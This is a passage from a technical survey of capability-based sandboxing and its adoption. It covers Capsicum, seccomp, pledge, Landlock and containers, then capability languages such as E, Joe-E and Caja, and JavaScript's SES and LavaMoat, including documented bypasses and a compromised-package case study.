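The second step is needed because ordinary descriptors allow some unexpected operations. For instance, a program with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions. Capsicum originally divided the possible operations into about 60 rights. A program can remove rights from a descriptor but never add them.

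In capability mode, the kernel refuses requests that depend on global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. A hijacked thumbnail program could write a misleading picture to `small.jpg`, but it couldn't read the user's other files or contact a server. If the program will need more files later, such as colour profiles, it can open their directory before entering capability mode, and can then open files only below that directory. The first version of Capsicum rejected any path containing `..`, because two cooperating sandboxes might otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape.

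Programs that need more authority after entering capability mode get it from a helper process outside the sandbox. The helper can send new descriptors over a Unix socket or do the job itself. FreeBSD provides a set of helpers called Casper for common jobs such as looking up internet addresses. Capsicum also added process descriptors, which let a program manage its helpers without using their process IDs.

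Helper processes make programs more complicated. According to slides from a 2025 talk at BSDCan, a conference for BSD developers, one program would need a single extra word under OpenBSD's pledge to send signals to other processes, but a separate Casper process under Capsicum.

### Four ported programs

Watson and colleagues tested Capsicum by adapting four existing programs.

| Program | Purpose | Lines changed | Time cost |
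|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 2 for capability mode, about 10 with restricted descriptors | Too small to measure |
| dhclient | Obtains a network address | 2 | Too small to measure |
| gzip | Compresses files | 409, or 16% of the program | 2.4 ms per run |
| Chromium | Web browser | About 100 | Not reported |

tcpdump suits Capsicum well because it opens a network device at the start and then just reads and prints packets. Even so, the first two lines weren't enough. The sandboxed program could still read the user's key presses from the terminal, so the researchers restricted that descriptor. Name lookups also stopped working, because the C library doesn't read its network settings until a program first needs them, and by then tcpdump had lost access to the file. The researchers fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. *A Taste of Capsicum*, the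 journal version of the paper, warns that modular software often postpones its setup in this way.

dhclient already had one process with administrator rights and another without, and the two new lines strengthened this division. The restricted process still held a raw network socket, and it could still write arbitrary log messages and alter the file that records network addresses.

gzip had no such division. The researchers left the code that opens files in one process and moved compression to a sandboxed one, which receives an input and an output descriptor for each file. Most of the 409 new lines handle messages between the two. To the researchers' surprise, the new version at first ran faster than the original. They had forgotten to pass on the compression level, so the sandbox was using the wrong algorithm. The compiler couldn't catch the mistake because the setting existed in both processes.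 The extra 2.4 ms doesn't depend on the size of the file, and at around 512 KB the two versions' times were within 5% of each other.

Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds, and a restricted descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to each system call. Creating a sandboxed process, exchanging a message with it and shutting it down took 1.5 milliseconds. As on earlier capability systems, separating domains took far longer than checking capabilities.

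### Chromium's six sandboxes

Watson and colleagues needed only about 100 lines of code to sandbox Chromium's page-displaying processes with Capsicum, although Chromium had 4.3 million lines. The change was small because Chromium's developers had already moved the risky work of displaying pages into separate processes. Watson and colleagues compared the Capsicum sandbox with the five others that Chromium used at the time.

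| Sandbox | Lines of code or rules | Weakness found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | Leaves network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
| Linux `chroot` | 605 | Needs administrator rights to start and doesn't restrict the network |
| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | Keeps its rules apart from the code, so the two can disagree |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | Gives every sandbox the same broad rules, including access to all of `/etc` |
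| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | Lets pages' processes read any file, and relies on over 1,000 lines of assembly code |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | None listed |

The comparison favours Capsicum, but Capsicum's designers carried it out, and a line count measures work rather than protection. The designers could also reuse code from earlier ports, such as the code for sharing memory that other developers had written for the Mac. The seccomp figure is out of date because it describes an early mode that allowed little more than reading, writing and exiting. Linux added programmable filters in 2012.

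FreeBSD's official Chromium package apparently never included the sandbox, according to a commenter in Hacker News' *FreeBSD Capsicum vs. Linux Seccomp Process Sandboxing*, who also says that no browser on FreeBSD uses any sandbox. The 2010 study is good evidence that experts can sandbox a well-divided browser with little code, but not that package maintainers would keep the sandbox working through years of updates.

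### Google's port to Linux

Meredydd Luff wrote an early Linux version of Capsicum as an intern at Google, and David Drysdale took over the work. In *Fwd*, Laurie (2013) forwarded Drysdale's announcement that the code was public. According to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for Linux*, the port supported capability mode, restricted descriptors and process descriptors.

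In June 2014 Drysdale asked Linux's developers to comment on a first set of changes adding Capsicum to the kernel. Drysdale (2014), in *[RFC PATCH 00/11] Adding FreeBSD's Capsicum security framework (part 1)*, lists 118 affected files and about 2,800 added lines. The kernel turned descriptor numbers into open files in roughly 100 places, and the code in each place now had to specify which rights the operation required.

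In *Capsicum for Linux*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2014) thought adding Capsicum to Linux might be "a hard sell". The changes were invasive, and seccomp could in theory enforce the same restrictions. Capsicum also didn't fit well into Linux's framework for security modules, which couldn't yet run several full modules together. But developers who had adapted programs to use Capsicum on FreeBSD could have reused that work on Linux.

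Paolo Bonzini, a developer at Red Hat, suggested attaching a seccomp-style filter to each descriptor instead. Drysdale answered that such a filter would miss important information. For instance, one Linux system call takes a list of reads and writes stored in the program's memory, which the filter can't inspect. Another developer, Pavel Machek, preferred Capsicum and considered filters too complex for the job.

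A second version in July used seccomp for most of capability mode, but kept the new rights on descriptors. Eric Biederman, a leading developer of Linux's namespaces, objected that Unix descriptors had been capabilities for over 20 years and didn't need another layer of rights. He argued that a program could instead run with a private view of the file system. Drysdale replied with the example of a program that unpacks an archive. With Capsicum, it could create files in the output directory but not read the ones already there. A private view couldn't separate those permissions, and setting one up required administrator rights.

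The Linux port of Capsicum probably stalled because it required changes across the kernel, overlapped with existing mechanisms and had too few supporters among the people who would have had to maintain it. Nobody seems to have rejected it outright. Ecosyste.ms' *Linux kernel with Capsicum support* dates the last change to June 2020 and marks the project as archived. Google's *(DEAD) Linux kernel w/FreeBSD Capsicum support ported to it* is an older copy. In a January 2026 mailing list exchange, FreeBSD developers agreed that the port was dead and that only FreeBSD still used its tests.

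Linux adopted some of the same ideas separately. Drysdale contributed `execveat`, a system call that can start a program from a descriptor. In 2019 Linux gained process descriptors similar to Capsicum's, and in 2020 it gained an option that keeps a file lookup inside a chosen directory, as Drysdale had proposed in 2014. Linux still lacks Capsicum's detailed rights on descriptors and its single call for giving up access to global names.

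### The thumbnail program in other sandboxes

With seccomp, the developer gives the kernel a small filter program that runs before every system call and can examine the call's number and numeric arguments. If the thumbnail program opens both files first, the filter can allow little more than reading, writing and exiting. This would confine a hijacked decoder almost as tightly as Capsicum does.

Seccomp works less well if the program has to open files later. The filter receives only the memory address of a file's name, and it can't safely check the name because another thread might change it after the check. The developer must therefore let the program open any file the user can open, or rely on another mechanism. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, adds that filters can easily be inconsistent, for example by blocking the `open` call but allowing `openat`, which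 can do the same thing.

OpenBSD's pledge replaces long lists of system calls with named groups called promises. After opening its files, the thumbnail program can limit itself to `stdio`, a group of 69 basic system calls. To open files later, it also needs `rpath` for reading or `wpath` for writing. These promises cover every file that the user's account can access, but the program can call `unveil` to limit itself to particular paths. If hijacked, it could still misuse any file on those paths. If the developer allows the thumbnail program to run other programs, they start without its pledge restrictions unless the developer sets promises for them too.

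Landlock is a Linux mechanism that attaches rules to files and directories. The thumbnail program could limit itself to reading from an upload folder and writing to an output folder. An attacker could still use everything in those folders and any file the program had opened before applying the rules. The first versions also left the network unrestricted, so the attacker could have sent the photographs elsewhere, but later versions can restrict TCP connections.

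A container uses Linux namespaces to give a group of processes its own set of file paths, process numbers, network interfaces and other global names. An administrator can put the thumbnail program and the upload folder in a container without changing the program's code. But the program keeps its ambient authority inside the container, so one malicious photograph could expose all the others. A compromised program can also attack the kernel, which all containers on a machine share, so container tools usually add a seccomp filter to reduce this risk.

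Anderson, one of Capsicum's designers, argues that seccomp needs namespaces to fully contain an arbitrary program. In 2017 Anderson also objected that creating those namespaces required administrator rights. Many Linux systems now let ordinary users create them, although this exposes more of the kernel to attackers.

### Counting sandboxed packages

For *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), Alhindi and Hallett searched the C and C++ source code of packages for four operating systems in 2023. They also counted how many of the processes running after a clean installation used a sandbox.

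| System | Mechanism found | Packages that use it directly | Sandboxed processes after startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | seccomp | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | seccomp | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | pledge or unveil | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | Capsicum | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

These package counts are approximate. Debian's total includes 97 packages for different versions of Firefox, and without them its share falls to about 0.5%. Between 17% and 45% of each system's packages depend on a sandboxed package, but this is weak evidence that they are safe themselves, because a program that calls the sandboxed OpenSSH client for one job still does everything else unprotected.

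Only 34 of the 43 FreeBSD packages in the survey's count appeared to call `cap_enter`. Some of the others may restrict their descriptors but keep their ambient authority, or enter capability mode through a wrapper function that the search missed. The survey also counted three FreeBSD browser packages, which seems to contradict the Hacker News comment. Perhaps their source code contains Capsicum calls that FreeBSD's builds don't enable.

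Alhindi and Hallett found no package that used Landlock to create a sandbox, but it was probably too early to judge its adoption. Linux added Landlock in 2021, and Debian 11 used an older kernel. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has since used Landlock.

The package counts also leave out the programs that FreeBSD's developers maintain as part of the system. A critic in the same Hacker News thread says that these developers have applied Capsicum to only "a handful of utilities", which seems a little harsh because they have also sandboxed small tools such as `wc` and `uniq`. These tools finish quickly, so they don't appear in a count of processes after startup. OpenSSH has used Capsicum on FreeBSD since version 6.5 to isolate the code that checks login details. FreeBSD's developers were still adding tests for process descriptors in January 2026, so Capsicum is still in use. But it controls access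 only in programs that enter capability mode, and most FreeBSD programs don't.

OpenBSD's 33 out of 36 is the most impressive result in the survey. The OpenBSD project maintains both the kernel and the basic programs, so its developers could add pledge to the programs themselves. But the count doesn't show how strict the sandboxes are. Firefox on OpenBSD has used pledge since 2018 and unveil since 2019, but isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that examines OpenBSD's defences, describes Firefox's pledge promises as somewhat wide.

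A program's protection can vary widely between operating systems. On Linux, the network tool arping uses seccomp to limit itself to nine system calls and checks the arguments of several of them. On OpenBSD, it makes two broader pledge promises, and on FreeBSD it has no sandbox. A more precise mechanism doesn't always produce a stricter sandbox. The developer of xwallpaper, which sets the desktop background, used seccomp to allow the same 69 system calls that pledge allows under `stdio`.

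### Seven developers and one small program

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) studied how developers use seccomp. They gave seven people with seccomp experience an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open and writes the result to a log file.

Six of the seven participants produced a working sandbox, and all six blocked everything except a list of allowed system calls. They all wanted to allow only what the program needed but disagreed about what that was, and their lists ranged from 9 to 27 system calls. They added between 19 and 298 lines of code. Only one participant also checked the arguments of system calls.

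Several of the working sandboxes had faults. Two participants forgot to allow the system call that the program uses to exit after an error. One of them, who had simply copied the output of a tool that records a program's system calls, also allowed too many calls, including some that the program makes only while starting up. A third participant did the same. Another participant allowed extra calls so that the program would run on other types of processor.

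With seven participants, the study can't show how common these mistakes are, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge. It also had no comparison group using pledge or Capsicum. But the participants were experienced developers working on a short, simple program, so less experienced developers would probably struggle more with a large one. The results make it risky to assume that every package in the survey is well protected.

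### Why other sandboxes spread further

One explanation is that Capsicum often requires developers to redesign their programs. Omar Polo, who develops gmid, a server for the Gemini protocol (a simple alternative to the web), needed 549 lines of code to support seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil, and 28 for Capsicum. In *gmid sandbox*, Polo describes Capsicum as probably the easiest of the three to understand but the least flexible.

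gmid has to run scripts that may need more access than the server itself. Under Capsicum and seccomp, the scripts would inherit the server's restrictions, so Polo split the server into two processes and sandboxed only the one that handles the network. With pledge, both processes could have a sandbox, because a newly started script can have different permissions. The 28 lines therefore understate the work involved in using Capsicum.

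*Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) describes a similar problem with web servers built with the Python framework Flask, which often handle each request in a separate thread. Capsicum applies to the whole process, so every thread gets the permissions that any of them needs. Starting a separate process for each request would solve this, but would use much more memory and slow down responses. The paper's system, also called Threadbox, can restrict a single thread or Python function. It is easier to add to existing programs, but it provides a weaker barrier than separate processes because threads share memory, so an attacker who takes over one can normally interfere with the others.

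Seccomp is probably ahead of Capsicum mainly because Linux has many more users than FreeBSD, and developers whose users run Linux cannot choose Capsicum. The need to redesign programs doesn't explain the gap, since gmid's developer had to split the server for both and write far more code for seccomp. Pledge has also spread further than Capsicum, even though OpenBSD is a small system too. Pledge's simplicity and the OpenBSD project's determination to sandbox its own programs probably mattered more than popularity.

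Seccomp and containers also let someone other than a program's developer restrict what the program can do. systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems, can apply a seccomp filter to a service without changing its code. This may account for many of the sandboxed processes on Fedora. Capsicum is harder to apply from outside, because an unmodified program will usually try to open a file by name and fail. Watson and colleagues considered having the shell open files and start each command in a sandbox, much as it opens both files for `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, but noted that even gzip sometimes needs to find and open files itself.

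Containers also let a developer package a program with the libraries it needs and run it on almost any Linux server. This is probably the main reason for their popularity, with isolation a secondary benefit. Capsicum makes a program safer but no easier to install, so a developer who isn't worried about attacks has little reason to use it.

The Hacker News critic blames FreeBSD instead, arguing that its developers, unlike OpenBSD's, hadn't spent years dividing programs into more and less trusted parts. The 2010 study partly supports this. Capsicum was easiest to add to dhclient and Chromium, which other developers had already divided, and dhclient came from OpenBSD.

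Anderson argues that Capsicum's more popular rivals are easier to adopt partly because they guarantee less. On this view, seccomp and pledge restrict the kinds of request a program can make, but often not which files and other resources it can use. For instance, a word processor with pledge's `wpath` promise, which allows it to write files, can overwrite any file its user can. This criticism was fair in 2017, but in 2018 OpenBSD added unveil, which limits the paths a program can access, and a way to set promises for programs that a pledged program starts. Capsicum can still be more precise, because it can give a program different rights to two files in the same directory without relying on their names.

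In 2010, Watson and colleagues conceded that programmability was the biggest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Dividing a program into processes turns ordinary function calls into messages between processes, which makes the program harder to write, debug and maintain. Developers also have to work out which divisions would improve security, and gzip's missing compression level shows how easily even experts can break a program while dividing it.

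## Security reviews of capability programming languages from E to Caja

The main difficulty with Capsicum is dividing a program into processes. Capability languages avoid this by separating objects instead, so two pieces of code that don't trust each other can share a process and call each other normally. Security then depends on the language and its libraries. Most of the flaws that reviewers and attackers found in E and Google's Caja were in the libraries or the code that checked programs, not in the basic rules about references.

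### An append-only log

The language E grew out of work at the company Electric Communities. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) uses E to explain how one object can get a reference to another. The first object may have the reference when the program starts, create the other object, receive the reference from its own creator, or receive it in a message from an object that already has it.

A capability language must ensure that code can use a resource, such as a file, only if it has been passed an object for doing so. This requires memory safety, no mutable global variables, and no globally accessible objects that grant such access.

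The following JavaScript gives a logging component an append-only file. The code protects the file only in a version of the language that meets these conditions, which ordinary JavaScript doesn't.

```js
function appendOnly(file) {
  return Object.freeze({
    append(line) { file.writeAtEnd(line); }
  });
}

startLogger(appendOnly(logFile));
```

`logFile` may have methods for reading and deleting the file, but the logger receives only a new object with one method, `append`. The variable `file` is visible only inside `appendOnly`, so the logger can add lines but cannot read or erase them. `Object.freeze` prevents the logger from replacing `append` with its own method, which would affect any other component that used the same object.

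A reviewer can check this by reading the function and finding out what other code holds `logFile`. The same check is much harder in ordinary Java, where a feature called reflection lets code open another object's private fields. The reviewer would have to read the whole program to be sure that nothing used reflection this way.

### The caretaker pattern

The logger can keep its reference for as long as it runs. If the owner might want to withdraw access, they can use a caretaker, which is Miller's name for the forwarding object that Redell proposed in 1974:

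```js
function makeCaretaker(log) {
  let active = true;
  return {
    forwarder: Object.freeze({
      append(line) {
        if (!active) throw new Error("access ended");
        log.append(line);
      }
    }),
    stop() { active = false; }
  };
}

const caretaker = makeCaretaker(appendOnly(logFile));
startLogger(caretaker.forwarder);
caretaker.stop();
```

The owner gives the logger only the forwarder and keeps `stop`. After the last line runs, every attempt to append fails. Miller's version in E forwards any message, so the same few lines work for every kind of object.

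A caretaker can be bypassed if the object behind it returns a direct reference to itself. If a method of the log did this, the logger could use that reference, and `stop` would have no effect on it. Miller's solution is a "membrane", which puts a similar wrapper around every reference that passes through it in either direction.

### CapDesk and the DARPA browser

CapDesk is a desktop that Marc Stiegler wrote in E. Programs written for it start with very little authority. When the user double-clicks a document or selects it in a dialog, CapDesk passes the program a reference to that document, much as the file pickers on Macs and Android phones do. The program can then divide its authority further. A mail program needs the address book and a connection to the mail server, but it can use somebody else's mathematics library without giving that library access to either.

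Miller acknowledges that CapDesk needs all of the user's authority to hand out parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk exposes that full authority. He also says CapDesk cannot restrict programs that the user starts in the normal way. Restricting existing applications such as Excel required a separate tool, Polaris, which ran each one in its own account with few permissions. In 2006 the two tools still didn't work together.

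Stiegler also built the DarpaBrowser, a web browser for CapDesk that could use a page renderer even if the renderer's author was malicious. DARPA paid for a security review of E, CapDesk and the browser. David Wagner and Dean Tribble carried it out and reported their findings in *A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture* (2002). Combex was a company that had invested in E.

E programs could use Java's libraries, which were not written with capabilities in mind. E therefore came with a database meant to list the Java methods that were safe to call. Wagner and Tribble found that it allowed a number of methods that broke capability rules. This was a serious mistake, because a malicious renderer could call such a method without breaking any rule of the language. But it was a mistake in applying the capability rules, and E's developers could correct it by removing the methods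 from the database.

The reviewers were hardly neutral. Tribble had written papers with Miller and helped to keep E's development going while Miller finished the thesis. Wagner later helped to design another capability language, which suggests that the review left a good impression of the approach. Such reviewers know where a design is likely to be weak, and the flaws they report are credible because they have no wish to embarrass the project. Their review is much weaker evidence of what they missed, or of how long a hostile expert would need to find a flaw. It also couldn't show whether other programmers would use E correctly. Four years later, Miller still described the browser as a proof of concept and not a practical product, so there was no real record of attacks to compare with the review.

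### Joe-E's restrictions on Java

Wagner's later language was Joe-E. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) defines it as a subset of Java, because programmers rarely switch to new languages. A verifier checks each source file and rejects anything outside the subset, but it never changes the program, so developers can keep using Java's compiler and debugging tools.

Some of the restrictions follow directly from the conditions for a capability language. For instance, global variables may contain only data that can never change. Others deal with ways to leak a reference or damage an object that are easy to overlook:

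- Suppose Alice's code calls Bob's, and Bob's passes a private reference to Chuck's. If Chuck's code fails and puts the reference in its error report, Java may deliver the report to Alice's code. Joe-E requires all such reports (Java's "exceptions") to be immutable, so they can't carry capabilities.
- An attacker can use up nearly all the available memory before calling an object, so that the object fails halfway through an update. Joe-E programs cannot catch errors of this kind, and so have no chance to exploit the half-updated object.
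- Java lets a class define code that runs when the system discards an object. An attacker can use this to rescue an object that failed its safety checks during creation. Joe-E forbids such code.

The largest job was "taming" Java's libraries, which means deciding which of their classes and methods a program may use. Java's `File` class shows why this is difficult.

| Operation in Java | Problem |
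|---|---|
| Make a `File` object from a path | Any code can reach any file open to the program |
| Ask a `File` object for its parent directory | Access to one file leads step by step to the whole disk |
| Make a `File` object from a directory and a name | If the directory is null, Java treats the name as a full path |

Joe-E blocks all three. Programs still need the third to find files inside a directory they hold, so Joe-E's library provides a safe version that first checks that the directory isn't null.

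Mettler and colleagues cite the DarpaBrowser review as a warning and say they left out methods when they were unsure. They still think they may have allowed something dangerous, and they call taming a "substantial weakness" in their approach. Somebody would also have to repeat the taming, because a language's I/O libraries grow with every release.

Their best example of what Joe-E's restrictions achieve is an image decoder, the component that caused trouble for the photo viewer in earlier sections. The viewer accepts only decoders that take an array of bytes, return an array of pixels and contain no data that can change. The verifier checks this. A malicious decoder can still return the wrong pixels, but it can't contact a server, open a file or keep data from one picture to the next. Capsicum would need a new process for each picture to guarantee that no data is kept. But Joe-E doesn't limit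 processor time or memory, so the decoder could still hang the viewer.

Joe-E's main application was the Waterken server, which runs web applications that don't trust one another inside a single Java process. Close worked on both Joe-E and Waterken, and the evidence about Waterken comes from people who wrote it. They report, for example, that doing without Java's common `finally` block was not a serious problem, which is useful testimony about whether experts can work within Joe-E's rules. Mettler and colleagues intended Joe-E for new programs and did not expect existing Java code to follow its rules. Any ordinary Java code in the same application can still break Joe-E's guarantees, so it needs a full review.

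### Proofs about JavaScript subsets

Formal analysis of these languages came late. Murray, a researcher at Oxford, complained that few people had properly analysed even the standard object-capability patterns.

In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly studied web pages that combine programs from several sources. If the page gives two programs separate sets of capabilities, neither should be able to interfere with the other. They proved that this holds in any "capability safe" language, and that a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja is capability safe.

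"Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications" found that a language can isolate programs without using capabilities. A more general property, authority safety, is enough. It concerns what code can affect, however the code got that power. The paper proved that a larger subset of JavaScript has this property, although that subset doesn't follow the object-capability model. The result supports Caja's rules but weakens the claim that capabilities are the only sound way to isolate programs.

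As with the EROS proof, these theorems are about a model and don't cover errors in the software that decides whether a program belongs to the subset. The analysts also soon worked with the designers. Miller and Jasvir Nagra, both from the Caja team, co-wrote *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011) with Taly, Erlingsson and others. This overlap matters less than it did for the DarpaBrowser, because other people can check a proof without trusting its authors.

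### Untrusted code on Google's pages

Google began Caja because a script on a web page has a great deal of ambient authority. For example, it can send network requests, read the site's cookies, monitor the user's key presses and redirect the browser (Nagra and Samuel 2010, *Beyond SOP*). Most sites therefore removed scripts from anything their users submitted. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) wanted to let webmail, wikis and online documents keep those scripts.

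Ben Laurie, who later helped to publicize Capsicum for Linux, announced the project in 2007. In the announcement, which Financial Cryptography (2007) quotes, Laurie explains that Caja restricts JavaScript to a large subset instead of changing it. A site used Caja roughly as follows:

1. It passed the visitor's HTML, style rules and JavaScript to Caja's compiler.
2. The compiler rejected or rewrote anything unsafe, and produced standard JavaScript that any browser could run.
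3. The site gave the resulting program a substitute for the page, which covered only the program's own part of it.
4. The site could pass in further objects, such as one for reading a particular document.

Google used Caja in a product with many users. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool* reports that Google Apps Script, which lets people write small programs for Google Docs, relied on Caja to embed those programs safely. Caja was therefore exposed to attackers in a way that the DarpaBrowser and Joe-E never were.

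### Holes in Caja

One of those attackers was Michał Bentkowski, a Polish bug bounty researcher. A script reaches most of the page through JavaScript's `window` object, so Caja has to supply a substitute. But JavaScript also lets programmers write a letter as a numeric code. According to Securitum's published account, Bentkowski wrote the "w" of `window` this way and got hold of the real object.

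Bentkowski then tried a newer notation for the same letter. Caja's parser, the part that reads a program's text, followed the 2009 version of the JavaScript standard and rejected the new notation as an error. But the parser also had a bug in how it handled comments, which Bentkowski used to get newer code past the parser, and the browser ran it. The flaws, which Google patched, allowed cross-site scripting on Google's Docs and Developers domains, meaning an attacker's script could run with the site's permissions.

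Other holes had similar causes. Google warned in May 2012 that an attacker could hide a script in the address of a background image, though only older browsers would run it. VulDB records another flaw in the handling of escape sequences in 2013, and Caja's developers issued an advisory about forbidden HTML elements in June 2019.

In each of these cases, Caja and the browser could interpret the same text differently. None of them involved a program that kept to Caja's rules and still obtained a reference it shouldn't have had. The proofs by Maffeis and colleagues can therefore be correct and still have given Google's users no protection against Bentkowski's attacks. Hostile testing is also valuable alongside friendly review, because Bentkowski had no stake in the design and targeted the parser directly.

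### The cost of rewriting and the end of Caja

The old parser also caused problems for honest programmers. They had to convert newer JavaScript before Caja would accept it, and Caja supported most but not all of HTML and CSS. Keeping Caja current would have meant following every change browser makers introduced.

Rewriting also slowed programs down. In browsers without "strict mode", a stricter form of JavaScript, Caja had to imitate it in software, adding checks to ordinary operations. Good measurements of the slowdown are hard to find. In January 2020 a user on the project's Google Groups mailing list, *Google Caja Discuss*, asked for advice about performance. The "broad conclusion" was not to use Caja. The discussion pointed to SES, a successor that relies more on the browser's own JavaScript engine.

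Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing it, including its security flaws. According to Google's notice, nobody had been actively maintaining Caja or keeping it up to date with web security research, and as a result Google's engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. The lack of maintenance was more to blame than the design, but the design made Caja hard to maintain because it had to account for everything a browser might do with a page.

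Later in 2021, Jupyter Notebook, a popular tool for data analysis, still used an outdated version of Caja to clean up untrusted input, according to Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-32798 log*. A publicly known bypass let a malicious notebook run code on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened it. Jupyter was using Caja as a filter, so the flaw is evidence of the danger of using abandoned security software, not evidence about capabilities. *Google Caja*, a recollection by one of its developers, lists `Object.freeze`, now a standard part of JavaScript, among the project's legacies.

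### Java's Security Manager

Java's own mechanism for running untrusted code, the Security Manager, dated from the language's first version and didn't last either. In later versions, an administrator wrote a policy that gave permissions to code according to its origin. When a program tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked whether the code making the request, and normally all the code that had called it, had permission. A method didn't need to be given a file object to open a file, so the Security Manager controlled access by the code's identity, which is closer to an ACL than to Joe-E.

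In *JEP 411*, Mullan (2021) proposed phasing out Java's Security Manager, and Java 17 marked it for removal. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley proposed disabling it permanently. They argue that it had long ceased to be the main protection for Java programs on users' computers, was rarely used on servers, and took a lot of work to maintain. They expected the change to make no difference to the vast majority of applications. It took effect in Java 24, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* states that a later version will remove what is left of the programming interface.

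Unlike Joe-E and Caja, the Security Manager came with every copy of Java for more than 25 years, and existing programs could run under it without keeping to a subset of the language. It still found few users, so Caja's disappearance is weak evidence against capabilities in particular. Both the Security Manager and Caja tried to separate trusted from untrusted code inside one process, and both needed constant work on large libraries or interfaces that other people kept extending.

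## Hardened JavaScript and LavaMoat under attack

Caja's successor, Hardened JavaScript, also called SES (Secure ECMAScript), restricts the objects a program can reach and avoids most of Caja's code rewriting. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses SES through a tool called LavaMoat, which limits what each software package inside an application can do. Attacks through such packages became frequent in 2025 and 2026. They show what LavaMoat could stop, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which it protected a user.

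### Lockdown, compartments and endowments

With SES, a program could run a logging plug-in from an unknown author and give it only the append-only log from the previous section:

```js
lockdown();
const plugin = new Compartment({
  log: harden(appendOnly(logFile))
});
plugin.evaluate(pluginSource);
```

1. `lockdown` freezes JavaScript's built-in objects. All the code in a program normally shares these objects, so one package can change how they work for the others. Cornelissen and Balliu (2025), in *NodeShield*, give the example of a security check that looks for a name in a list of permitted names. An attacker could replace the built-in `includes` method with one that always returns "true".
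2. `Compartment` gives the plug-in its own global object. This contains harmless built-ins such as `JSON`, but not `fetch`, the browser's function for network requests, or `document`, which represents the page. If the plug-in generates more code and runs it with `eval`, that code gets the same restricted globals.
3. `log` is an "endowment", an object that the host passes in, and here it is the plug-in's only authority. `harden` goes further than `Object.freeze`, because it also freezes everything reachable through the object's properties.

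As with Joe-E, the plug-in can still hang the program by looping forever.

Freezing the built-ins breaks some legitimate code. In JavaScript, code cannot assign a property to an object that inherits a frozen property of the same name, so a library that sets its own `toString` method by ordinary assignment may fail. SES works around this for common cases. LavaMoat added a stronger workaround in 2023 to make the tool easier for developers to use, according to its *Changelog*.

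### A policy for every package

A JavaScript application may contain hundreds of packages from npm, the main public collection, and each normally has the same authority as the application. Halltari and Obici explain in *Supply chain attacks* how LavaMoat restricts these packages. LavaMoat produces a policy file that lists the globals each package may use and the other packages it may import. When the developer builds the application, LavaMoat wraps each package separately and gives it only what the file lists for it.

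The policy identifies a package by both its name and its position among the application's dependencies. If it used only the name, an attacker could publish a package with a trusted name and receive the trusted package's permissions.

LavaMoat can write this file automatically by analysing the packages' code. This saves work, but the policy then describes what a package does, which may be more than it should do. The permissions are also broad, so a package with `fetch` can contact any server the browser allows. A package that lacks `fetch` may be able to import one that has it and get that package to make the request, which is a confused deputy problem. Cornelissen and Balliu's similar system, NodeShield, deals with this by showing reviewers each package's permissions together with those of everything it imports.

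### A compromised text-colouring package

chalk is a popular package that colours text in terminals. In September 2025 an attacker published a malicious version, 5.6.1. On a website that included it and handled cryptocurrency payments, the attack worked roughly like this:

1. The malicious code replaced the page's `fetch` function with its own version.
2. When the site requested data that contained a payment address, the new function passed the request to the real `fetch`.
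3. It then replaced the address in the reply with one of the attacker's, choosing the one that looked most similar.
4. The user approved a payment to the attacker.

The malware also looked for a wallet such as MetaMask and changed payment requests on their way to it.

In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici tested the same version under LavaMoat, with a policy generated from the harmless version 5.6.0. That policy gave chalk only two globals, both describing the user's browser. When the malicious code tried to replace `fetch`, JavaScript raised an error because the global object was frozen. The code also had no access to the wallet or the real `fetch`, so it couldn't have made its own network requests.

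The test was a demonstration that depended on the older policy. If the developer had regenerated the policy with 5.6.1 installed, LavaMoat could have given the malware the permissions it needed.

### MetaMask, Agoric and Salesforce

*The Attacker is Inside* (Kumavis and Naugtur, 2022) describes LavaMoat as already protecting MetaMask in October 2022. MetaMask's owner, ConsenSys, claimed more than 30 million monthly users that year, which probably makes the wallet the most widely used application with capability restrictions on individual packages. *Integrating Snow into MetaMask* (Weizman) gives the example of a small package that works with the cursor in a text box. Before LavaMoat, an attacker who took over that package could have stolen the user's private keys.

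MetaMask opened its plug-in system, Snaps, to the public in 2023. Halltari and Obici, in *MetaMask Snaps*, describe three layers around each plug-in: an isolated browser frame, LavaMoat for the packages that run the plug-in, and an SES compartment for the plug-in itself. The plug-in's manifest lists the permissions it requests. If the user grants network access, for example, MetaMask adds `fetch` to the compartment. Some permissions let a plug-in obtain the user's keys, and the sandbox can't protect a user who grants one of these to a malicious plug-in.

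Mark Miller, the designer of E, and Dean Tribble, who had reviewed the DarpaBrowser, co-founded Agoric. The company developed much of SES and of Endo, a set of tools for building programs with SES. Agoric's blockchain started in 2021 and runs contracts (programs that hold and transfer assets) written in Hardened JavaScript. Agoric uses capabilities more fully than MetaMask does, because developers write its contracts for SES from the start, but its network has far fewer users.

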